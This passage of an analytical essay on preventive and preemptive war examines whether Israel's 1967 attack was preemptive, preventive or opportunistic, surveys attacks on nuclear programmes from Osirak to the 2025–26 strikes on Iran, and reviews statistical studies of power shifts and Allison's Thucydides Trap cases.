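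Egypt may have been about to attack. Several Egyptian memoirs and interviews describe a plan for air strikes on the morning of 27 May, which Nasser called off at the last moment after American and Soviet warnings. Cohen thinks the targets were Israel's air bases and probably Dimona. But Egyptian military records are closed, so historians cannot establish whether Nasser cancelled an order or only rejected a proposal from his army commander, Abdel Hakim Amer. The historian Roland Popp disputes the whole story, and Kurtulus finds his criticism convincing. If the plan existed, it was probably meant to start a conventional war in which Dimona was one target among several, so it would not be strong evidence that Egypt wanted a preventive war against Israel's nuclear programme.

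Cohen also argues that Israel assembled its first nuclear devices during these days. The evidence for this is weaker, but it comes from several people. In 1981 Munya Mardor, who had run Israel's weapons development authority, published a diary entry for 28 May 1967 that describes teams assembling and testing a "weapon system" but does not call it nuclear. An anonymous source told Cohen that Israel had improvised two or possibly three nuclear devices. In 1999 Yitzhak Yaakov, the colonel who had been in charge of weapons development, described a plan to explode one in an empty part of eastern Sinai as a demonstration if Israel faced destruction. Geisler (2019), in *The Israeli Nuclear Drama of May 1967*, adds the testimony of a former radiation-safety officer whose job was to monitor a device's plutonium core.

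The only support in the government minutes is a remark Eshkol made to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. He mentioned a weapon that might be significant and that other countries had "in hundreds, even thousands". Cohen infers that he meant a nuclear bomb, which seems likely, but the wording is vague and someone may have edited it. Cohen also warns that Yaakov was recalling events from 32 years earlier and had already written a fictional version of them.

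These accounts make it likely that Israel assembled at least one device, but not that its leaders planned to use it. Cohen believes that the project's scientists and managers acted largely on their own initiative, because they could not imagine doing nothing while the country was in danger. He doubts that the government seriously considered a demonstration. American policymakers did not know about the work, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019). Egypt's build-up thus seems to have hastened Israel's nuclear armament, which Nasser had threatened to prevent.

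### The claim of a Soviet plot

In *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007), Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that the Soviet Union gave Egypt the false warning to provoke an Israeli attack, which would have given Soviet forces an excuse to intervene and destroy Dimona before Israel had usable nuclear weapons. They also argue that the pilots over the reactor in May were Soviet and were flying the new MiG-25, which NATO called the Foxbat.

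If Ginor and Remez are right, the Soviet Union was planning a preventive strike and needed Israel to start the war. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews and memoirs of Soviet veterans. Daigle (2009), in a review of *Foxbats over Dimona*, finds it highly circumstantial. The claim about the flights, for example, relies on a short biography of a Soviet pilot on a US Air Force website, and nearly all the other evidence is consistent with Egyptian MiG-21s. Ginor and Remez argue that Soviet officials would not have put such a decision on paper. This may be true, but it means that a lack of documents could never count against their theory.

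After the book appeared, a spokesman for the Russian air force confirmed in writing that Soviet pilots had flown MiG-25s over Dimona in May 1967. Official Israeli histories do not support this. Even if the spokesman was right, the flights would show only that the Soviet Union was interested in the reactor, not that it planned to bomb it.

Egyptian minutes of talks in Moscow from 25 to 28 May are a more serious problem for the theory. Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Egyptian defence minister that Egypt had already won politically and militarily, and that "what you achieved is enough". The Soviets were slow to promise weapons and agreed to speed up deliveries only for July and August. Ginor and Remez could reply that a plan to make Israel strike first required Egypt to hold back. But the Soviet ambassador in Israel also warned Eshkol against military action, which makes little sense if Moscow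 wanted him to attack. When Israel attacked, the Soviet Union let it destroy the Egyptian air force and reach the Suez Canal. Moscow threatened to intervene only on 10 June, when Israeli troops were advancing in the Golan Heights.

Careless intelligence or an exaggerated warning meant to protect Syria would explain the message of 13 May with far fewer assumptions. At the time, the CIA doubted that Moscow had encouraged Nasser's later moves. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study on a Pentagon website, also concludes that the Soviets did not intend to bomb the reactor.

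### How the two sides compared

The case for each label depends partly on how well Israel expected to do, and the balance of soldiers and weapons looks very different depending on how they are counted. Kurtulus gives totals for Israel and for Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq combined. He also reports figures for only the forces ready for use, from a CIA memorandum cited by Popp.

| | Israel | Arab states |
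|---|---|---|
| All troops, including Israeli reserves | 264,000 | 410,000 |
| All tanks | 800 | 2,200 |
| All warplanes | 350 | 810 |
| CIA: Israeli troops mobilised, Arab troops near Israel | 280,000 | 117,000 |
| CIA: fighters assigned to operational units | 256 | 222 |

Israeli pilots also had better training and more flying hours. On 23 May the CIA concluded that Israel could defend itself on every front at once, or hold three fronts while mounting a major offensive on a fourth. Two days later Israel sent Washington a Mossad estimate that described Israeli forces as badly outgunned. Robarge (2005), in *Getting it Right*, recounts that CIA analysts dismissed the estimate in five hours as probably a "gambit" to obtain weapons, public commitments and approval for an attack. Johnson later recalled telling Eban that if Egypt attacked, "you will whip hell out of them".

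The Americans expected Israel to win whether or not it struck first, but they thought striking first would help. The CIA's *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States*, dated 26 May, estimated that Israel would win control of the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it attacked first, and in two or three days if Egypt did. In the second case, Israel might lose up to half its air force. Ginsburgh (1967), in the White House staff memorandum *Who Would Win a War?*, thought losses of a quarter to a third more likely and expected Israel to reach the Suez Canal in seven to nine days. Striking first could therefore save Israel many aircraft and pilots.

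### Preemption, prevention or opportunity

The Israeli government called its attack preemptive. Its formal decision, which Dayan drafted, said that the armies of Egypt, Syria and Jordan were deployed for an attack on several fronts that threatened Israel's existence. This fear was plausible, since all but one of Israel's main air bases were within range of Arab artillery, but it fits late May better than early June. On 25 and 26 May, when Israel most strongly expected an Egyptian attack, it did not strike. By 5 June Egypt's best armoured division was in defensive positions behind the Sinai passes, and life in Egypt was returning to normal. *The Six Day War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that military intelligence had by then concluded that Nasser was prepared for a confrontation, which is a weaker conclusion than that he would start one within days.

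Israel's delay weakens the case for calling its attack preemptive, even if American pressure explains the delay. Eshkol said after the war that without Johnson's messages he would have urged the government to fight earlier. But Israel had waited ten days without suffering the attack it feared, so it had less reason on 5 June to believe that the attack was hours away.

Kurtulus proposes a stricter test, under which a preemptive war requires an acute crisis with forces on high alert, rough parity in offensive strength, and offensive weapons on both sides that the enemy could destroy. He thinks the war fails this test because the crisis had eased after 23 May and because Israel kept its aircraft in concrete shelters behind strong air defences. The second reason is doubtful, since the CIA expected Israel to lose up to half its air force to an Egyptian first strike, and Egyptian fighters had twice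 flown over Dimona and escaped. Kurtulus also tests the military facts, while the usual definition of preemption depends on what the attacker believed. His point about the timing is stronger, because Israeli leaders could also see the crisis easing.

The case for prevention starts from what Israel expected to happen if it kept waiting. On 3 June, the CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) described a fast-growing belief in Israel that time was running out, and that it must soon strike or get "iron-clad" guarantees from the West to avoid an eventual fatal defeat. Two days earlier, a senior Israeli official had told the head of the CIA that Israel had already lost the advantage of surprise by delaying. Egypt was consolidating its positions in Sinai, and Jordan and Iraq had joined its alliance.

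Israel also could not stay mobilised for long, because most of its soldiers were reservists with civilian jobs. Egypt could keep a large regular army in Sinai at much lower cost. If the two sides agreed to a freeze and Israel sent its reservists home, the balance on the border would move in Egypt's favour, and Egypt could not credibly promise never to exploit it. This is a commitment problem much like those in the bargaining model, except that power would shift over weeks rather than years.

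Many Israeli leaders seem to have worried even more about deterrence. They had said they would fight if Egypt closed the straits, and they thought accepting the blockade would invite further challenges. Kurtulus treats this concern as circumstantial evidence for a preventive war. It only partly fits Levy's narrow definition, since a loss of reputation does not itself change how well an army would fight. It would easily fit Renshon's broader definition, which includes the loss of prestige.

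The case for preventive war also depends on a high chance of a later war. Karsh (2017), in *The Six-Day War*, argues that Arab rejection of a Jewish state made another all-out war a "foregone conclusion". If so, Israel lost little by fighting while it could win easily. In April 1967, however, American intelligence agencies thought that the threat of great-power intervention would probably keep both sides from trying to settle the conflict by force. The crisis a month later showed that the agencies had been too optimistic, but it did not show that war was inevitable.

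Popp rejects both labels. In *Stumbling Decidedly into the Six Day War* (2006), he calls it a war of choice, arguing that Israel knew it was stronger and that the blockade gave it a chance to change the status quo with some appearance of legitimacy. The American estimates and Rabin's confidence in his air force support the first claim. Sudetic (2014), in *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973*, objects that this confuses the real military balance with the one Israelis perceived, and many of them did fear annihilation. Officials considered temporary burial sites for thousands of dead. But the generals who pressed for war tended to be more confident than the public, so public fear is weak evidence about their motives.

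Opportunity does not explain why Israel spent two weeks seeking a diplomatic solution, or why Eshkol and Eban resisted the generals for so long. It may better explain why Israel went on to take the Golan Heights after defeating Egypt and Jordan. The preventive motive seems the strongest of the three for the decision of 4 June, but it was short-term. In 1955 Israel feared a large delivery of weapons that would change the military balance for years. In 1967 it had no comparable forecast of long-term decline, and it mostly feared a bad settlement while a hostile army stayed on its border. Egypt's vice president was due to begin discussing such a settlement in Washington two days after Israel attacked.

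## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes since 1945

Egypt's plan to bomb Dimona in 1967 was not unusual. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. He also describes many cases in which leaders seriously considered an attack but decided against it.

A state with a few deliverable nuclear weapons can threaten the cities of an enemy whose army it could never defeat, and that enemy can no longer safely invade. An unfinished weapon gives the state almost none of this power, so the shift is sudden when it acquires its first weapons. The enemy knows that attacking will become much more dangerous after that point, so it has a deadline for any preventive attack.

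A nuclear programme also depends on a few sites that an attacker can hit before a bomb is built. The hard part of making a bomb is usually obtaining the explosive material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, which requires a plant with rows of centrifuges or other specialised machines. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and chemists must then separate it. Without a reactor or an enrichment plant, even good bomb designers lack the material they need.

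A state may still be tempted to attack after its rival has built its first bomb. A small arsenal may be kept at a few airfields or missile bases, where an attacker could hope to destroy all of it. That hope fades once the rival has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in reply.

### The American debate over the Soviet Union

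For four years after 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) describes how strongly the expected loss of that advantage influenced American strategy, and how often officers and officials discussed preventive war. Outside the government, Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a confrontation while the monopoly lasted.

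At first the United States lacked the means to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme. It had 9 bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. The United States also had less time to act than it expected. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came in August 1949.

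Some Americans then called for war more openly. In September 1950 the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week. But NSC 68, a policy review from that spring, had rejected a surprise attack because it probably would not force a surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant.

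The debate revived after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The following spring, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. President Eisenhower worried about the permanent cost of deterrence, but he refused to do this. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok without government or communications. The national security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled out preventive war.

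The Office of Net Assessment report attributes the American decision not to attack mainly to a moral aversion to starting wars. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin would take far fewer risks than Hitler. Practical obstacles could explain each decision on its own, but they changed from a shortage of American bombs in 1946 to a growing Soviet arsenal in 1954. The policy stayed the same throughout, which gives the moral explanation some support.

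### American and Soviet plans against China

By the early 1960s the United States expected China to build a bomb. According to Fuhrmann, President Kennedy's options included striking the Chinese plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

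Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against an attack. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would hardly alter the balance, because China could not use it without inviting its own destruction. He also doubted that the United States had found all the important plants, so even a successful raid might not prevent a test. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

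China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they had thought was not ready. One planner had therefore been right to doubt how much they knew. Fears of what China would do with the bomb proved exaggerated, and in 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing to seek Chinese help against the Soviet Union.

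The Soviet Union considered attacking China after their troops fought on the border in March 1969. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The United States gave no encouragement, and Nixon had told his advisers days earlier that a Chinese defeat would be against American interests. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport, and border talks opened in October.

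Soviet leaders left no clear public account of why they did not attack, and they may have meant the threat mainly to make China negotiate. They also had good reasons not to carry it out. China already had some bombs and a few ways to deliver them, so if a raid had missed even one, China could have destroyed a Soviet city. Even a raid that destroyed every bomb might still have led to a long war against the most populous country in the world.

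### North Korea, Pakistan and the cost of retaliation

North Korea deterred an attack in 1994 without relying on nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found irregularities in North Korea's nuclear accounts, and the country had announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

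The raid itself looked easy, but North Korea could retaliate with artillery within range of Seoul. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework signed that October, North Korea would shut down its reactor in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The deal broke down in 2002 and 2003, with each side accusing the other of violating it, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The framework had stopped the Yongbyon reactor from producing plutonium for about eight years, with far less harm than a war would have caused.

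India came close to attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi considered a joint operation with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and that she approved a raid but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. Pakistan was also considering attacks on Indian nuclear plants in 1984, so India's own facilities were at risk. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992.

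Some states lack the means to attack alone. In the 1970s the Soviet Union noticed what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. The United States declined.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They included only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In their statistical tests, such cases were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic, or when the two states' foreign policies diverged.

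Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The coefficient is on the statistical model's own scale, not a percentage, but it is almost three times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but not that the data include the right cases.

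Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and that fear of condemnation had no visible effect. This is hard to reconcile with North Korea in 1994 or with India's decisions over Kahuta. Part of the conflict may come from their data, which count a government that planned a raid but dropped it for fear of retaliation as having seriously considered an attack, along with governments that went ahead. The statistics are therefore better evidence of which programmes alarm other states than of what stops an attack at the last moment. Fuhrmann himself writes that the expected military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

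Most of the attacks took place during wars that began for other reasons. Iranian jets slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power reactor at Bushehr. In 1991 American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but often missed. The United States did not attack some plants because it did not know that they existed or where they were.

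Of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime delayed the target's programme more than those in wartime, though even the peacetime delays were modest. The successful raids came well before the target was close to a bomb, when its programme still depended on one or two vulnerable sites. An attack is also hardest to justify at that stage under the *Caroline* test, which requires an immediate danger.

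### Osirak and the argument over its effect

France sold Iraq the Osirak reactor for research and placed it under IAEA inspection. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium, or divert its highly enriched fuel. After sabotage and diplomatic pressure on France failed to stop the project, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate.

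Israeli leaders said they had to act before Iraq's Osirak reactor started, because bombing it later would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed this. If he was right, Israel had more time than its leaders thought. The heads of Mossad and military intelligence had urged Prime Minister Menachem Begin to wait.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid had mixed effects. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no real weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and had him start a secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Some of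 Hamza's other claims about Iraq proved false, but the effort almost certainly expanded enormously.

Braut-Hegghammer also accepts a point that defenders of the raid stress, that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq struggled with enrichment for years and by 1991 had produced only a few grams of highly enriched uranium. France at first said it was willing to rebuild the reactor but never did. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam had told colleagues before the raid that an Arab bomb would make a conventional war against Israel possible. The raid's defenders argue that he would have sought a weapon anyway, and that Israel was right to remove the quickest way to get one.

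But Osirak may not have been a quick route to a bomb. Its design was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt, after which France could have cut off the fuel. Saddam's ambitions and the reactor's limits are both well documented, so the dispute is over whether he would have started a secret programme in the 1980s without the raid. The timing supports Braut-Hegghammer, since Saddam ordered the enrichment effort within months of the raid, but her evidence does not show that Iraq was closer to a bomb in 1991 than it would have been without the attack.

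A less disputed effect of the raid was that Iraq replaced the reactor Israel had destroyed, which foreigners had been able to visit, with hidden plants. Before the 1991 war, the United States had only a partial idea of what Iraq was building.

### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

After the 1991 war, UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. They left in 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and returned only in November 2002. By then American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad.

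The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American investigators later established that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. About 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

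Because Iraq had hidden so much before 1991, intelligence agencies took missing evidence as a sign of better concealment. Saddam could not prove that he had nothing, and he wanted Iran to remain unsure. Debs and Monteiro's model of attacks on suspicion fits this case well. The suspicion may also help explain why the United States invaded rather than bombed. An air strike needs a known target, and a government that believes the programme is hidden may conclude that it has to occupy the country to find it.

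American leaders may also have had other reasons for wanting to overthrow Saddam. Levy describes the fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main rationale they offered the public, which leaves open how much it motivated them. But that fear did much to win support for the war, and it was based on a wrong estimate.

### Syria in 2007

Israel had much better information about Syria. In the spring of 2007 it showed the United States photographs from inside a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, which North Korea had helped to build. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Bush's memoir, which Fuhrmann cites, Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared severe "blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. American intelligence analysts were sure that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons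 programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, and Israel said nothing about it publicly for more than ten years. The silence made it easier for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating, since he never had to admit what he had lost. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Syria had depended on North Korea for the technology, and its civil war broke out less than four years after the strike.

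Al-Kibar is the clearest success among these attacks. Israel knew of the one site that mattered, Syria could not easily replace it, and Assad preferred not to fight.

### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

Iran was a much harder target. Its programme had many sites, including an enrichment plant at Fordow buried under roughly 80 metres of rock. Iran made its own centrifuges and had trained thousands of specialists. The United States and Israel had already tried sabotage, including a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, and Israel had killed several Iranian scientists.

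In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It was complying when President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, which made any later American promise less credible. Iran then expanded its programme, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This material was close to weapons grade, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the lower levels. With further enrichment, it would have been enough for about ten bombs.

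On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, missile forces, military commanders and scientists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within months. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building one. No Iranian strike was imminent, so the attack was preventive, although Israel called it preemptive. Israel had a window of opportunity because it had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate.

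Only the United States had bombs that might reach Fordow. On 22 June American B-2 aircraft dropped 14 of them on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran responded by firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. The fighting killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Both figures were guesses about how fast Iran could rebuild, and the attackers were about to lose their best source of information, the IAEA's inspections. On 12 June Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November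 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had not regained full access.

### The war of 2026 and Iran's remaining programme

The ceasefire lasted eight months. In February 2026 Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, and on 28 February the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. The American government gave several reasons for the war, including the nuclear programme, regime change and the mass killing of Iranian protesters. Fear of an Iranian bomb was clearly part of the case for war, but it was probably not the main cause. The timing may be better explained by opportunity, since Iran was weaker than it had been a year earlier.

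This time Iran retaliated on a much larger scale. It had kept its reply small in June 2025, when the United States attacked three sites and stopped, but it had much less reason for restraint once its enemies were trying to bring down its government. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a danger Fuhrmann had listed years earlier when weighing a strike on Iran. The result was the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. By November the Pentagon put the war's military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion.

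The war endangered other countries' reactors too. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike on 17 May damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant then needed backup power from diesel generators.

A ceasefire in April and a memorandum signed on 17 June failed to end the war, and fighting resumed on 8 July. The United States carried out more strikes in early November while Trump claimed progress in negotiations, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled, exchanges of fire were continuing at a lower intensity than in the first weeks, and an American naval blockade was in place.

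The bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except a new one at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025. Diplomats believed that the new plant was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the IAEA did not know its exact location, its condition or whether it held nuclear material.

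The enriched uranium matters even more, because a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade. In April Trump said the United States would work with Iran to dig up and remove the material. Seven months later the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access for inspectors and warning that nobody had verified the stockpile, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026).

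Iran has long denied wanting a bomb, and there is no public proof that it has decided to build one. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged installations, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Eslami has an interest in making the bombing look futile. But Iran did not depend on a foreign supplier for its centrifuges as Iraq and Syria did for their reactors, so his claim about rebuilding is plausible if the war leaves Iran the money and time.

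Iran's enemies therefore know less about its programme than they did before June 2025, which gives them a reason to strike again. In early December Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

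## How often shifting power leads to war, and what holds states back

Historians have studied 1914, 1941 and 1967 closely because a war began or spread in each of those years. Even if a power shift came before every such war, a government could not tell from this how likely a shift is to lead to war. Suppose 20 wars followed shifts in power. If there were only 25 shifts, four in five led to war, but if there were 1,000, only one in fifty did. Historians write less about peaceful shifts, so famous cases make the danger look greater than it is. A fair estimate also requires the rate of war between states whose relative power is steady, because they sometimes fight too.

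Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined all 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. His data did not let him separate the two types. He mainly looked for wars in which a state satisfied with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. This rule can miss states like Japan in 1941, which wanted to expand but also feared decline. The 29 per cent is a share of wars, so it does not give the chance that a power shift will lead to one.

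In the preventive wars Lindley studied, the attackers had, on average, less than half the power of their targets. This may not contradict Levy's view that weak states rarely start preventive wars, because Lindley's index counts population, steel and energy as well as soldiers. A small country with a good army, such as Israel, can score as weak even when it expects to win.

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found three preemptive wars among the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the war of June 1967. He did not count preventive wars, so his result does not show that they are equally rare. Classing the wars of 1914 and 1967 as preemptive also does not rule out a preventive motive. In 1914, for example, the German fear of Russia's future strength came well before the rush to mobilise. If the preventive motive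 was the main one in both wars, only China's intervention in Korea remains on Reiter's list.

### What the statistical tests found

A proper test has to compare pairs of states that went to war against pairs that did not. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, noted that nobody had yet done this in a general way. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when states went to war, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present but had no consistent effect. Both findings can be true because, if the motive were present in 60 per cent of wars and also in 60 per cent of peaceful years, historians would often find it in the archives, but its presence would not help predict war.

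Levy doubts that such studies measure the right thing. They usually combine military, economic and demographic data into one index, which rises slowly as a country grows. The index would barely reflect the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, Egypt's purchase of Czech arms or Iraq's nuclear programme, though sudden gains like these should alarm a rival most. States also differ in which military threats they fear. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army, while Britain worried about German bombers.

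Bell and Johnson got a different result by measuring expected power instead of current power. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), they built a statistical model to forecast each state's future strength, and from that its future chance of winning a war against a particular rival. As that chance rose, the rival became more likely to start a war against it. The bargaining model predicts this pattern, and their measure seems closer than Lemke's to what the theory is about. But leaders at the time may have expected something quite different from the statistical forecasts.

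*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extended Lemke's work on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. It presents evidence that war is more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt. Expensive credit limits what a rising state can offer its rival today, as in the two-period example of the bargaining model, although it also makes war harder to pay for. The paper's theoretical model also implies that an unlikely but extreme power shift is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one.

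Even with perfect measurements, the effect of power shifts on war would be hard to estimate, because governments react to the danger. The political scientists Kim and Morrow argue that when everyone can see a shift coming, the dissatisfied state wins concessions as it grows, so its grievances do not build up into a major war. Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* that fear of attack also deters visible build-ups. The most dangerous shifts may therefore be missing from the data. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". Power shifts could thus have a weak average effect and still pose a serious danger in the few cases where they are sudden.

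### Allison's 12 wars in 16 cases

The political scientist Graham Allison gives a much better-known and more alarming figure. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases over the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Allison named the trap after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

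Allison's team tried to avoid selection bias by including every case since 1500 instead of a sample. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the team relied on leading histories to identify rising and ruling powers, because scholars have no agreed measure of national power. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. Of 95 interstate wars since 1816, only six met the project's criteria.

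Relying on histories may bring the bias back, since historians are more likely to describe a rivalry as a struggle for supremacy if it ended in war. The political scientist Steve Chan also finds the choice of cases unclear. In a 2019 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, he notes that Allison includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs but leaves out Prussia's challenge to Austria. That omission removes a war from the list, so not every error inflates the total. But with only 16 cases, omissions can change the rate of war a great deal. If the list lacked 12 peaceful transitions, the true rate would be 12 in 28, or 43 per cent instead of 75.

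Other critics dispute how Allison classified the cases. In a review for *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Levy objects that Allison treats the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, even though Germany mainly feared Russia. Germany was rising relative to Britain but expected to decline relative to Russia.

The 12 wars also began in different ways. In the 1520s France pushed its allies to invade Hapsburg lands to reverse the rise of Charles V, which fits the idea of preventive war well. But in 1630 the rising power, Sweden, invaded Germany. So even a perfect count of wars during power transitions would not give the rate of preventive war.

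The same 16 cases also fit other explanations. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts them by whether alliances were involved and finds war in nine of the ten cases with alliances but only three of the six without. Sixteen cases are too few to settle which explanation is better.

Levy agrees with Chan that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but he points out that they could still make war much more likely. Allison's figure is a poor estimate of how much they raise the risk.

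### Bismarck's refusals in 1875 and 1887

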